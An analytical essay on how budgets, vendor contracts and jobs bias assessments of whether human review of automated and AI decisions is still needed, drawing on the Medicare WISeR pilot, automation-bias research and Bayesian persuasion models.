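# How institutional incentives bias assessments of whether human oversight is needed

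## What an assessment of human review has to show

Many organisations pay people to check individual outputs or actions of automated systems, either before they take effect or soon afterwards. For example, a doctor approves a prescription renewal that software has prepared, or a programmer clicks "allow" before an AI agent runs a command on a company's computers. This is called human review, and it is one part of human oversight, which includes all the ways people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Review takes time and money, so as a system improves, somebody eventually proposes stopping the review. The organisation or its regulator may then commission an assessment, which is a pilot, audit, experiment or any other study that helps decide whether review should continue.

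Those who fund, conduct or judge these assessments often benefit from a particular answer. A software company can sell its product more easily if the product needs no human review, and reviewers keep their jobs if it does. How much these incentives can bias a result depends on which numbers are used in the decision and how much they would have to change to alter it.

### Forms of human review

Human review can be stricter or looser, and an organisation that gives up one form may keep another. Under separate approval, a person must agree to each action before it takes effect. Under a looser arrangement, the system acts and a person reviews each case afterwards. Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, is designed to move from the first arrangement to the second. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026),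 a physician approves every renewal in the first phase before it goes to a pharmacy, and a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it is issued in the second. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that 250 patients are planned for the first phase and 1,000 for the second.

In still looser forms of review, people check only a sample of cases, or check no individual cases and watch the system as a whole, with the power to stop it. Sampling can add little protection. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) works through the example of a car parts supplier with three defects in its last million units. A day's delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects without inspection, and inspecting 260 of them raises that to 99.7%. A sample is more useful as an alarm, because a single defect in it suggests that the supplier's process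 has changed.

The timing of human review also matters. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on oversight while a system is running, because a person can then still step in before an output does harm. A later EDPS checklist (2026) accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower.

Legal rules have often depended mainly on whether a person took part. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, defines a decision as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that UK rules have been more permissive towards such decisions since 5 February 2026, provided that safeguards accompany them. More organisations can therefore decide for themselves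 whether human review is worth having.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a system gets a share e of its cases wrong, and each error that nobody stops costs L. A check costs c per case. Reviewers stop a share k of the errors, which is their catch rate. Without review, the average case costs e × L. With review, it costs c plus the loss from the errors that slip past, e × (1 − k) × L. Review is the cheaper arrangement when

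**e × k × L > c**

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads bank statements and invoices.

If 2% of cases contain an error and each error loses $5,000, the expected loss per case is $100, so a $15 review pays for itself only if it catches at least 15% of errors. A measured catch rate of 40% implies that each review prevents $40 of expected loss, which justifies keeping the reviewers, while a rate of 10% implies only $10, which justifies removing them. Whoever influences the measured catch rate therefore influences whether the reviewers are kept.

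Such a measurement can rest on very few errors. This system makes about 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers who stop eight of them have a catch rate of 40%, reviewers who stop two have a rate of 10%, and break-even is three. Stopping two out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true catch rate from about 1% to 32%, so a study of this size could lead to the removal of reviewers whose true catch rate is twice the break-even rate. The result also depends on which 20 errors the study happens to include, since some are far easier to spot than others.

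An earlier version of the rule comes from the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming, who held that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspect none otherwise. In the example, the 2% error rate is well above the threshold of 0.3%. But Deming's formula, as Baudin gives it, has no term for defects that the inspector misses. That omission may be tolerable when someone checks a steel part with a gauge, but not when a clerk is reviewing the four-hundredth file of the day, and the catch rate k corrects for it.

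The simple rule leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers overturn. Suppose each of these wrong reversals also costs $5,000. Reviewers with a 40% catch rate are worth $25 per case after their own cost, and they lose all of it once they overturn about one correct output in 200. A study that counts only catches will therefore overstate their value. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) models the effects of review more fully, for fraud screening. Dropping review lets through fraud that reviewers would have caught, but it also keeps the machine's block on fraud that they would have approved. The model offsets that benefit with the cost of legitimate payments that the machine blocks.

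The break-even point is open to influence as well as the catch rate, because it depends on the error rate. If the error rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, reviewers need a catch rate of 60% to break even. Below 0.3%, even perfect reviewers save less than the $15 they cost. Error rates that low are hard to establish, though. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that an evaluator needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.1%. By the same formula, 250 error-free cases rule out only rates above about 1.2%.

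The loss per error is even harder to estimate. Baudin points out that in manufacturing it is mostly damage to a firm's reputation, which is hard to price. Some assessments, called noninferiority studies, don't price errors and test only whether results without review are worse by more than a set margin. Choosing that margin still requires a judgement about how much loss is acceptable.

### Why the answer is open

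All this matters more because one cannot presume that human review helps. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green found no policy that required pre-deployment testing of how people and the algorithm work together. In Green's reading, most of the research indicates that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. The policies also make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

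Much of the trouble is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less carefully oneself. People fail to act because the system raised no alert (errors of omission), or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission). Expertise does not prevent this. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. In a study that Green cites, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk-assessment algorithms, but often to detain people whom the algorithm would release. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their algorithm's errors.

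People may review a system's actions less carefully as the system improves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop reading what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, by the AI developer Anthropic, reports a company experiment in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent. If that is right, e and k tend to fall together, and a catch rate measured on last year's system is weak evidence of the rate on this year's.

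The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human alone outperformed the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing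 when to trust the AI.

The same group's update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. It again finds that humans working with AI do better than humans alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

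These numbers are only suggestive for a decision about review. That decision depends on the comparison with the AI alone, which was measured for only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the update. Results also vary enormously between experiments. Most participants in the 2024 sample made a choice with AI advice in front of them, which is close to review but not the same as approving a finished action. Measures such as average accuracy count trivial and ruinous errors equally, so a reviewer who gets a few easy cases wrong but prevents a catastrophe can appear to do more harm than good. Vaccaro and colleagues say their result does not mean that combining humans and AI is a bad idea.

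When an assessment finds that reviewers add little, the finding can be true, biased or both. It is biased if the evaluator left out the kinds of error that reviewers are good at catching. It can be both if a company tests overworked reviewers with a bad interface, measures their catch rate honestly, and tests no other arrangement because this one gives the answer the company wants. This is motivated design, which means choosing a study's questions, cases or measures, knowingly or not, so that a preferred answer becomes more likely. Motivated design can equally favor human review, as when a professional body that wants to keep review tests rested volunteers who know that errors are coming.

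### Failed review and unneeded review

The product e × k × L can fall below c for two reasons. If e × L is smaller than c, review is unneeded because too little is at stake in each case. If e × L is large but the catch rate k is small, the errors matter and reviewers miss most of them. The example with a 10% catch rate is of this second kind, since $100 per case is still at risk. The table shows what the organisation could do about it per 1,000 cases, assuming that the system can mark 200 cases as uncertain and that half of the 20 errors fall among them.

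| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Loss from errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Review of every case, catch rate 10% | 18 | $90,000 | $15,000 | $105,000 |
| Review of the 200 uncertain cases, catch rate 10% | 19 | $95,000 | $3,000 | $98,000 |
| Better review of every case at $30, catch rate 40% | 12 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |

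An assessor who compares only the first two rows will recommend removing review, and the arithmetic will be correct. But the same weak reviewers are worth their cost if they concentrate on the uncertain cases, and a better review at twice the cost has the best result in the table. The first two rows therefore show only that one way of arranging review fails, which is not enough to conclude that the system can do without it.

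Employers can try many changes before giving up on human review. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that review can be nominal because reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, all of which an employer can supply. Mitchell and colleagues list further changes: reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, they rotate between tasks, and nobody reviews work whose approval benefits them. Employers can also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

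None of this is certain to work. Green calls the scope for improvement an open empirical question and doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and agencies typically adopt an algorithm because it outperforms the people who must then check it. The claim that review can be fixed therefore needs evidence too, since someone who wants to keep reviewers can repeat it for years without showing that review works. Green would still require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the oversight they propose works, and says the answer to failing oversight is "certainly not to simply remove" it. For decisions that need little discretion, where the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green accepts that it should make most or all of the decisions.

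Even a sound case for stopping review is conditional, because Deming's rule assumes that somebody continuously monitors the production process and keeps out batches made while it was out of control. Papadakis applied the rule to examples from manufacturing in 1985 and found that it matched practice in the cases examined. Deming's aim was to improve processes until full inspection could end, but in several of the factories inspection of every part remained necessary indefinitely. An office that stops reviewing may also lose its main source of information about e, and so be unable to notice that the calculation has changed.

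### The parties to an assessment

Five roles recur in these disputes. The sponsor commissions or pays for the assessment, and the evaluator designs it or carries it out. A decision-maker, such as an agency head or a regulator, then keeps, reduces or removes review. The reviewers are the people whose work the assessment measures. The affected people are those an uncaught error could harm, such as patients, benefit claimants or customers.

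One organisation can fill several of these roles. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that Doctronic supplies the analyses of cases in which its own system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The state office monitors the pilot. The people affected usually fill only their own role, which matters for the value of L. If $500 of the $5,000 lost through each error falls on the organisation and $4,500 on the claimant, an organisation that counts only its own share has an expected loss of $10 in the average case. A $15 check would then cost more than it saved at any catch rate. If the organisation also counts the claimant's share, reviewers who catch 40% of errors save more than twice what they cost.

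## Who gains when human review is removed or kept: budgets, contracts and jobs

When an office pays for review but claimants bear most of the losses from errors, the office has a reason to end review before anyone has measured what share of errors reviewers catch. Reviewers and their professions have reasons to keep it. Either interest can shape an assessment before any data are collected, because budgets and contracts largely determine what is assessed and which findings the sponsor can accept.

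### Savings counted before the test

Officials sometimes argue against constant human review because they lack the money for it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas attached conditions, which Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. AI agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only if the agency has a very good risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

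These conditions limit the damage an agent can do, so they lower L, the loss per error. They don't measure how often the agents go wrong or how many errors people used to stop. A department may have no money for review and have to decide where to spend what it has. But an assessment that starts after the reviewers have left comes too late to recommend keeping them. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for humans in the loop because of the security threat from AI. In Will's account, neither official cited a catch rate.

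A budget can have the same effect before anyone has lost a job. Suppose an agency uses the system from the earlier example, with a 2% error rate and a loss of $5,000 per error, on 100,000 cases a year. Review costs $15 a case, or $1.5 million a year, and the finance office cuts that amount from next year's budget because it expects the pilot to succeed. The pilot then shows that reviewers catch 40% of errors, which prevents $4 million of losses a year. If only a tenth of those losses would have fallen on the agency, keeping review saves it $400,000 but costs $1.5 million that is no longer in its budget. The managers who run the pilot can work this out in advance, which gives them a reason to find review unnecessary. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the recovery of welfare debts, also had a savings target.

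### The price of attention

Budget pressure can grow as the system improves, because attentive reviewers become more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox (summarised in Knowledge at Wharton). Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

In the model, a reviewer sees the system's output and chooses how hard to check it. The employer cannot observe the effort and pays according to whether the final output is correct. Effort changes that only when the system was wrong in the first place. So if the employer pays a bonus B for each correct output, careful checking raises the reviewer's expected pay by e × k × B, where e is the system's error rate and k the catch rate of a careful check. A reviewer for whom the check costs s in effort will make it only if

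**e × k × B > s**

The bonus must therefore exceed s / (e × k), a threshold that doubles whenever the error rate halves. If a careful check takes a reviewer $1 of effort and catches half of the errors, the bonus must be above $100 at a 2% error rate and above $400 at a 0.5% rate. The employer also pays the bonus on almost every case, because almost every output is correct whether or not anyone checked it. In the running example, the check takes $1 of effort and prevents $50 of expected loss, but the employer would have to pay about $100 to get it. It is then rational for the employer to give up on review, even though review is worth fifty times the effort.

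Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the error rate. More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for a whole batch of correct outputs, may slow this growth. But as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs, it must rise without limit as errors become rarer.

The result assumes that pay cannot be negative and that reviewers respond only to money. An employer who could fine a reviewer $100 for each missed error would get the same effort for about $2 a case, but few people would sign such a contract. In practice, many nurses and engineers also check things because they care about the outcome. Still, there is some evidence that incentives matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much overreliance on AI to systems that give people no reason to put effort into checking.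 Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged job applications. Those with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one or none. This finding is consistent with the model, but automation bias alone could also explain it.

Yin and colleagues propose giving reviewers a reason to check carefully by planting errors and paying for each one caught. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the reviewer earns $40 for each catch, careful checking becomes worthwhile at an expected cost of about $1 a case, however reliable the system is. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

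According to Knowledge at Wharton, leaders may respond to the paradox by delaying the AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Many employers will presumably do none of these and keep paying a flat wage. Their reviewers will become less attentive over time, and a study of those reviewers will correctly find a low catch rate. The flat wage is partly responsible for that result, but an assessor who never asks how the reviewers are paid will attribute it to human limitations.

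### From the requirement to the exit

Vendor contracts give interested parties several more ways to bias assessments of human oversight, and most of these have appeared in a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Medicare, the US public insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get approval first. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to request approval in advance for certain services or accept a review before payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to handle these requests and reviews and encouraged them to use AI.

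The first opening is the requirement, the statement of what the system must do and how well. An agency usually writes it, but often learns what is possible from firms that already use or sell the technology. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) describes CMS's market research among private insurers with experience of such tools. Some insurers reported almost instantaneous approvals where the clinical criteria were very clear. Speed is easy to measure and automated systems are good at it, whereas a requirement about wrongful denials would be harder to write and meet.

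The main federal rules on testing AI products before purchase are in memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Agencies should test proposed systems, as far as practicable, before they choose a vendor, and contracts must let them regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance. A companion memo, M-25-21, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that largely determine whether someone receives a benefit. The agency must test these systems before deployment and assess their impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system. Agencies can waive these duties, and limited pilots can be exempt, which is a problem because agencies often decide whether to keep human review during a pilot.

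A launch deadline can override testing rules. About a month before WISeR began, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would launch with software that lacked some functions and had not been fully tested, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for them. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and said it had no other option because CMS would not delay the start. Automatic approval would have protected patients from wrongful denials in the meantime, but Medicare would have learned nothing about whether the reviews worked.

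A vendor's incentives also depend on how it is paid. A vendor paid a flat fee gains nothing from any single decision, though it still wants the agency to renew its contract. A vendor paid per automated case gains whenever a case leaves human review. A vendor paid a share of savings gains when spending falls, whether or not the spending was wasteful. Payment terms can also create the opposite bias, toward keeping human review. Medicare's regional claims contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they have little reason to deny a sound claim or to review fewer claims.

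Outsiders need access to data to check an agency's conclusion about whether human review is needed. M-25-22 requires contracts to specify who has which rights to data and to protect agencies from dependence on one vendor, for instance by letting them move their data elsewhere. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. These terms help the agency, but they don't give outsiders access. In a June 2026 letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on WISeR. Much of what the public now knows came out through EFF's lawsuit.

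In December 2025, OMB supplemented M-25-22 with another memo, M-26-04, which deals mainly with the truthfulness and political neutrality of large language models. Vendors must give users a way to report bad outputs and supply documents such as model cards, which describe a model and its limits. An agency could meet these requirements without learning how many errors its reviewers catch.

The last opening for bias is the cost of restoring human review after ending it. Suppose the agency with 100,000 cases dismisses its reviewers after a study finds that they catch only 10% of errors. If the study is right, the agency and its claimants together gain $5 a case, or $500,000 in the first year. If the true rate is 40% and nobody notices for six months, the extra errors cost $1.25 million more than the review would have, and hiring and training a new team might add $600,000. Over that first year,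 ending review has a positive expected gain only if the chance of the second outcome is below about 21%. The protections in M-25-22 cover data and software but do not preserve a team of experienced reviewers, and the manager who ended review may have a different job by the time those reviewers are needed.

### Payment for averted spending

WISeR's vendors earn money only when a request or claim fails. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each denied request as

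**regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The benchmark is Medicare's average recent spending in that area on the service and most of what providers bill alongside it. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that vendors don't earn money for savings that predate them. The quality multiplier is 100% for vendors that earn at least 85% of the quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest. When a provider skips the advance request and the vendor then rejects the claim, the amount billed replaces the benchmark.

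For a service with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 5%, a denial earns the vendor $237.50 with the top quality score and $213.75 with the lowest. An approval earns nothing. EFF criticises how small the penalty for low quality is, and these figures support the criticism, since a vendor that falls from the top band to the bottom can recover the lost income by denying about 11% more requests. The savings are also partly assumed, because, as CMS acknowledges in a footnote, nobody knows what a provider would have billed without WISeR.

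HFMA reports that the American Hospital Association called the structure a "perverse incentive" in a letter to CMS. The association put the vendors' share at 10–20%, lower than the 25% in the current guide. An executive at Humata, one of the vendors, said the companies had no say in the payment model.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* answers the agency's critics. An appropriately licensed clinician must review every denial and confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The vendor receives at most one payment per patient and service, bears the cost of handling resubmissions, and loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a vendor.

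These are real deterrents, but the financial ones work only when someone contests the denial. Suppose a contested wrongful denial costs the vendor $60 in extra work and earns nothing, while an uncontested one earns $237.50. Wrongful denials are then profitable on average if doctors and patients leave more than about one in five uncontested. It is easy to see why they might give up. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection under the new rules and skipped a third trip that the clinic had asked for.

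Clinician review is well placed because it falls on the decisions that can hurt a patient, and it seems to change many outcomes. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas about 62% of requests succeed on first submission, and 84% after physician review at the vendor, Cohere Health. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved later. Some of these may have needed only a missing document, so the figure doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors. However, the clinicians work for the vendor, which loses a possible payment each time they overturn a denial. If someone later proposes dropping their review because they nearly always agree with the software, the record won't show whether the software was accurate or the clinicians had learned what their employer preferred.

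WISeR's exemptions also give vendors an incentive to be strict. Providers can skip reviews for at least a year once a vendor has approved 90% or more of their requests. Vendors calculate this rate from their own decisions and earn nothing on requests from exempt providers, so a vendor that denies more requests keeps more providers under review. CMS limits this incentive by forbidding vendors to set the threshold above 90%.

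Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six states with trends elsewhere. In the first six months, patients received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections for back pain than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, though the gap narrowed after March. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Until someone can, people who want savings will cite the drop as proof that the pilot works, while its opponents will cite it as proof of harm.

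According to EFF's records, two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warnings to four of the six vendors between January and March. The agency questioned Virtix's "denial patterns", found 459 overdue letters at Genzeon in New Jersey and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. Genzeon and Zyter, the Arizona vendor, mostly blamed a hurried start. In a survey, sixteen hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the procedure within about two. Hanson notes that the warning letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

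The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the launch of WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a bill that would bar funding for the pilot, but it stalled, and the temporary law that funds WISeR expires on 11 December 2026.

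### Reasons to keep reviewers

People who want to keep human review also have interests at stake, most obviously their jobs. Reviewers can also influence a study of their work, since they know the cases and can try harder while it lasts. If they catch 40% of errors during a four-week trial but 10% in an ordinary month, the trial results will justify keeping them even though their usual performance would not.

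But the people whose jobs are at risk often know the most about the errors. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski passed on complaints from some Department of Veterans Affairs employees about incorrect information from claims-processing technology. The employees have an obvious interest in complaining, but they also see the outputs every day. It is better for an assessor to check their complaints against a sample of claims than to discount them because of who made them.

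Reviewers can also be sincerely wrong about their own value. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan, which shows that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they see only some of the outcomes. For example, a doctor who overrules software's recommendation to send a patient home does not find out whether the patient would have been fine.

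Professions have a collective interest in deciding who, or what, may do their work. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a state dental board whose members were mostly practising dentists. Many dentists sold teeth whitening, and after non-dentists began offering it for less, the board ordered them to stop. Most of the complaints that prompted this were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Rail unions and medical boards have likewise defended human roles against automation. Dentists do have relevant expertise, and a board may be right that a task needs a professional, but it would probably make the same claim even if the task did not need one.

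Organisations may want a human in the process for reasons other than catching errors, such as having someone to blame when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person has limited control over the system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Early public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave less weight to the confusing behaviour of the machines.

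A reviewer who catches no errors can still save an organisation money if having the reviewer's name on the file shifts losses onto somebody else. With a 2% error rate and a $15 check, the organisation saves money when this shifts more than $750 of its own loss per error. A token reviewer may also keep the organisation outside rules that apply only to "solely" automated decisions. Such an organisation has no reason to commission an assessment, because a measured catch rate near zero would show that its safeguard does not work. Some human review therefore survives because nobody has tested it, and the reviewers gain little from this apart from their wages.

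Companies that supply reviewers by the hour also lose business when review ends. A manager whose rank depends on the size of a department might lose rank, while a colleague who was promoted for an automation project needs that project to succeed.

### Deliberate distortion and self-serving judgement

Many people whose interests affect an assessment don't recognize a bad result as bad, because their interests have already changed how they read the evidence. Psychologists and economists call this self-serving bias and have measured it in experiments. It differs from deliberate concealment, in which a manager buries a result they know is bad.

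Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review several experiments on self-serving bias in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In one, pairs of participants received the same file from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement while legal costs grew the longer they took. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was close. Even with this bonus, those who played the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those who played the driver.

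A second experiment varied when participants learned their role. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, guesses were about $18,600 apart and 28% failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6% among pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Much of the bias therefore arose during reading, as people gave more weight to the facts that helped their side. An evaluator who knows which answer the sponsor needs before reading the pilot data is in the same position as the first group.

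Professional training does not seem to stop auditors from favouring a client. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) reports a study in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though nobody was paying them to favour the company. In another experiment, people who played a seller's auditor valued a fictional firm more highly than those who played the buyer's auditor. The gap remained when the researchers paid them for private estimates that matched those of impartial experts, which suggests that they believed their valuations and were not just trying to please a client.

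Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues build a theory on such findings in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). In the process they call "moral seduction", auditors make a series of small accommodations to a client, each of them defensible, and still believe they are independent. The experiments support the first step better than the whole account, because they lasted minutes or hours and involved no lasting relationship with a client. Real evaluators also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which could reduce the bias, while larger fees could increase it. None of these studies tested people assessing human review of AI.

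Penalties for fraud deter people who knowingly distort results, but are less effective against people who believe what they write. Warnings about bias also do little. When Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues told participants about self-serving bias before they bargained, they expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking each side to list the weaknesses of its own case, however, cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. In a dispute over human review, this method would require a vendor to write down how its system could fail without anyone noticing, and the reviewers to say which of their checks have never caught anything.

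## How an interested party chooses a test: the formal models

A sponsor can influence a decision about human review by choosing the test that produces the data, without falsifying or misreading any of it. Economists study that choice with models in which everyone reasons perfectly. This assumption rules out self-serving bias, so any distortion in the models comes from the choice of test.

### The persuasion model

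*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model, using the example of a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. The numbers in that example also fit a vendor that wants a regulator to end human review of its system. The regulator will end review if it believes the chance that the system is safe without it is at least 50%. Before any test, both sides put that chance at 30%. The vendor doesn't know whether the system is safe, but it profits from ending review either way. It may choose any test, as long as the regulator knows how the test works and sees the true result.

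Without a test, the regulator keeps review. With a perfect test, it ends review 30% of the time. The vendor can choose a test that leads the regulator to end review more often than that.

A test raises the regulator's belief when the system passes and lowers it when the system fails. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two beliefs must average out to the original 30%. If P is the chance of a pass, then

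**P × (belief after a pass) + (1 − P) × (belief after a fail) = 0.3**

The vendor wants P to be as large as possible. The belief after a pass has to reach 0.5, or the regulator will keep review. Raising it above 0.5 would lower P without changing the regulator's decision. The belief after a fail should be zero, because the vendor loses an approval whenever a safe system fails. The equation then reduces to P × 0.5 = 0.3, so P is 60%.

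Out of 100 such systems, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe. Sixty pass, and half of those are safe, so the test passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, or 3/7.

| Test | Safe systems passed (of 30) | Unsafe systems passed (of 70) | Review ended | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 70 |
| The vendor's best test | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

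The regulator gains nothing from the vendor's test. Without it, the regulator wrongly keeps review for 30 safe systems. With it, the regulator wrongly ends review for 30 unsafe ones, and a 50% threshold means that it considers the two mistakes equally bad. It still follows the result, because after a pass it has no better option. (The model settles ties in the vendor's favour, but a test that passed 29 unsafe systems would give the regulator a positive reason to agree.)

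Such a test doesn't have to look suspicious. Suppose unsafe systems go wrong in seven equally common ways, and the vendor picks test cases that expose four of them. All the published figures are true, yet 3/7 of the unsafe systems pass, along with every safe one.

Opponents of automation can do the same. If the regulator starts out 70% confident that a system is safe, it will end review by default. A reviewers' association could sponsor a test that fails every unsafe system and 3/7 of the safe ones, which would preserve review 60% of the time. The vendor already gets what it wants, so it has no reason to pay for any test.

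The sponsor's advantage depends on the regulator making an all-or-nothing decision. If the regulator ended review for a share of cases equal to its belief that the system is safe, that share would average 30% whatever test the vendor chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow also analyse a lobbyist who funds a study for a politician choosing from a continuous range of policies, and find that the lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none. They infer that if slanted studies do help sponsors in practice, the readers may not be fully rational, the sponsors may be able to distort results afterwards, or the interests at stake may differ from those in the example.

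### Hidden designs

If the regulator can't see the test's design, the vendor would like to substitute a test that every system passes. A rational regulator expects this and ignores the pass, so its belief stays at 30% and review continues. Hiding the design therefore helps the vendor only when the regulator takes the result at face value. A vendor facing a rational regulator benefits from proving which test it ran, for instance by registering the design in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating gives the sponsor more than an openly chosen test with truthful results.

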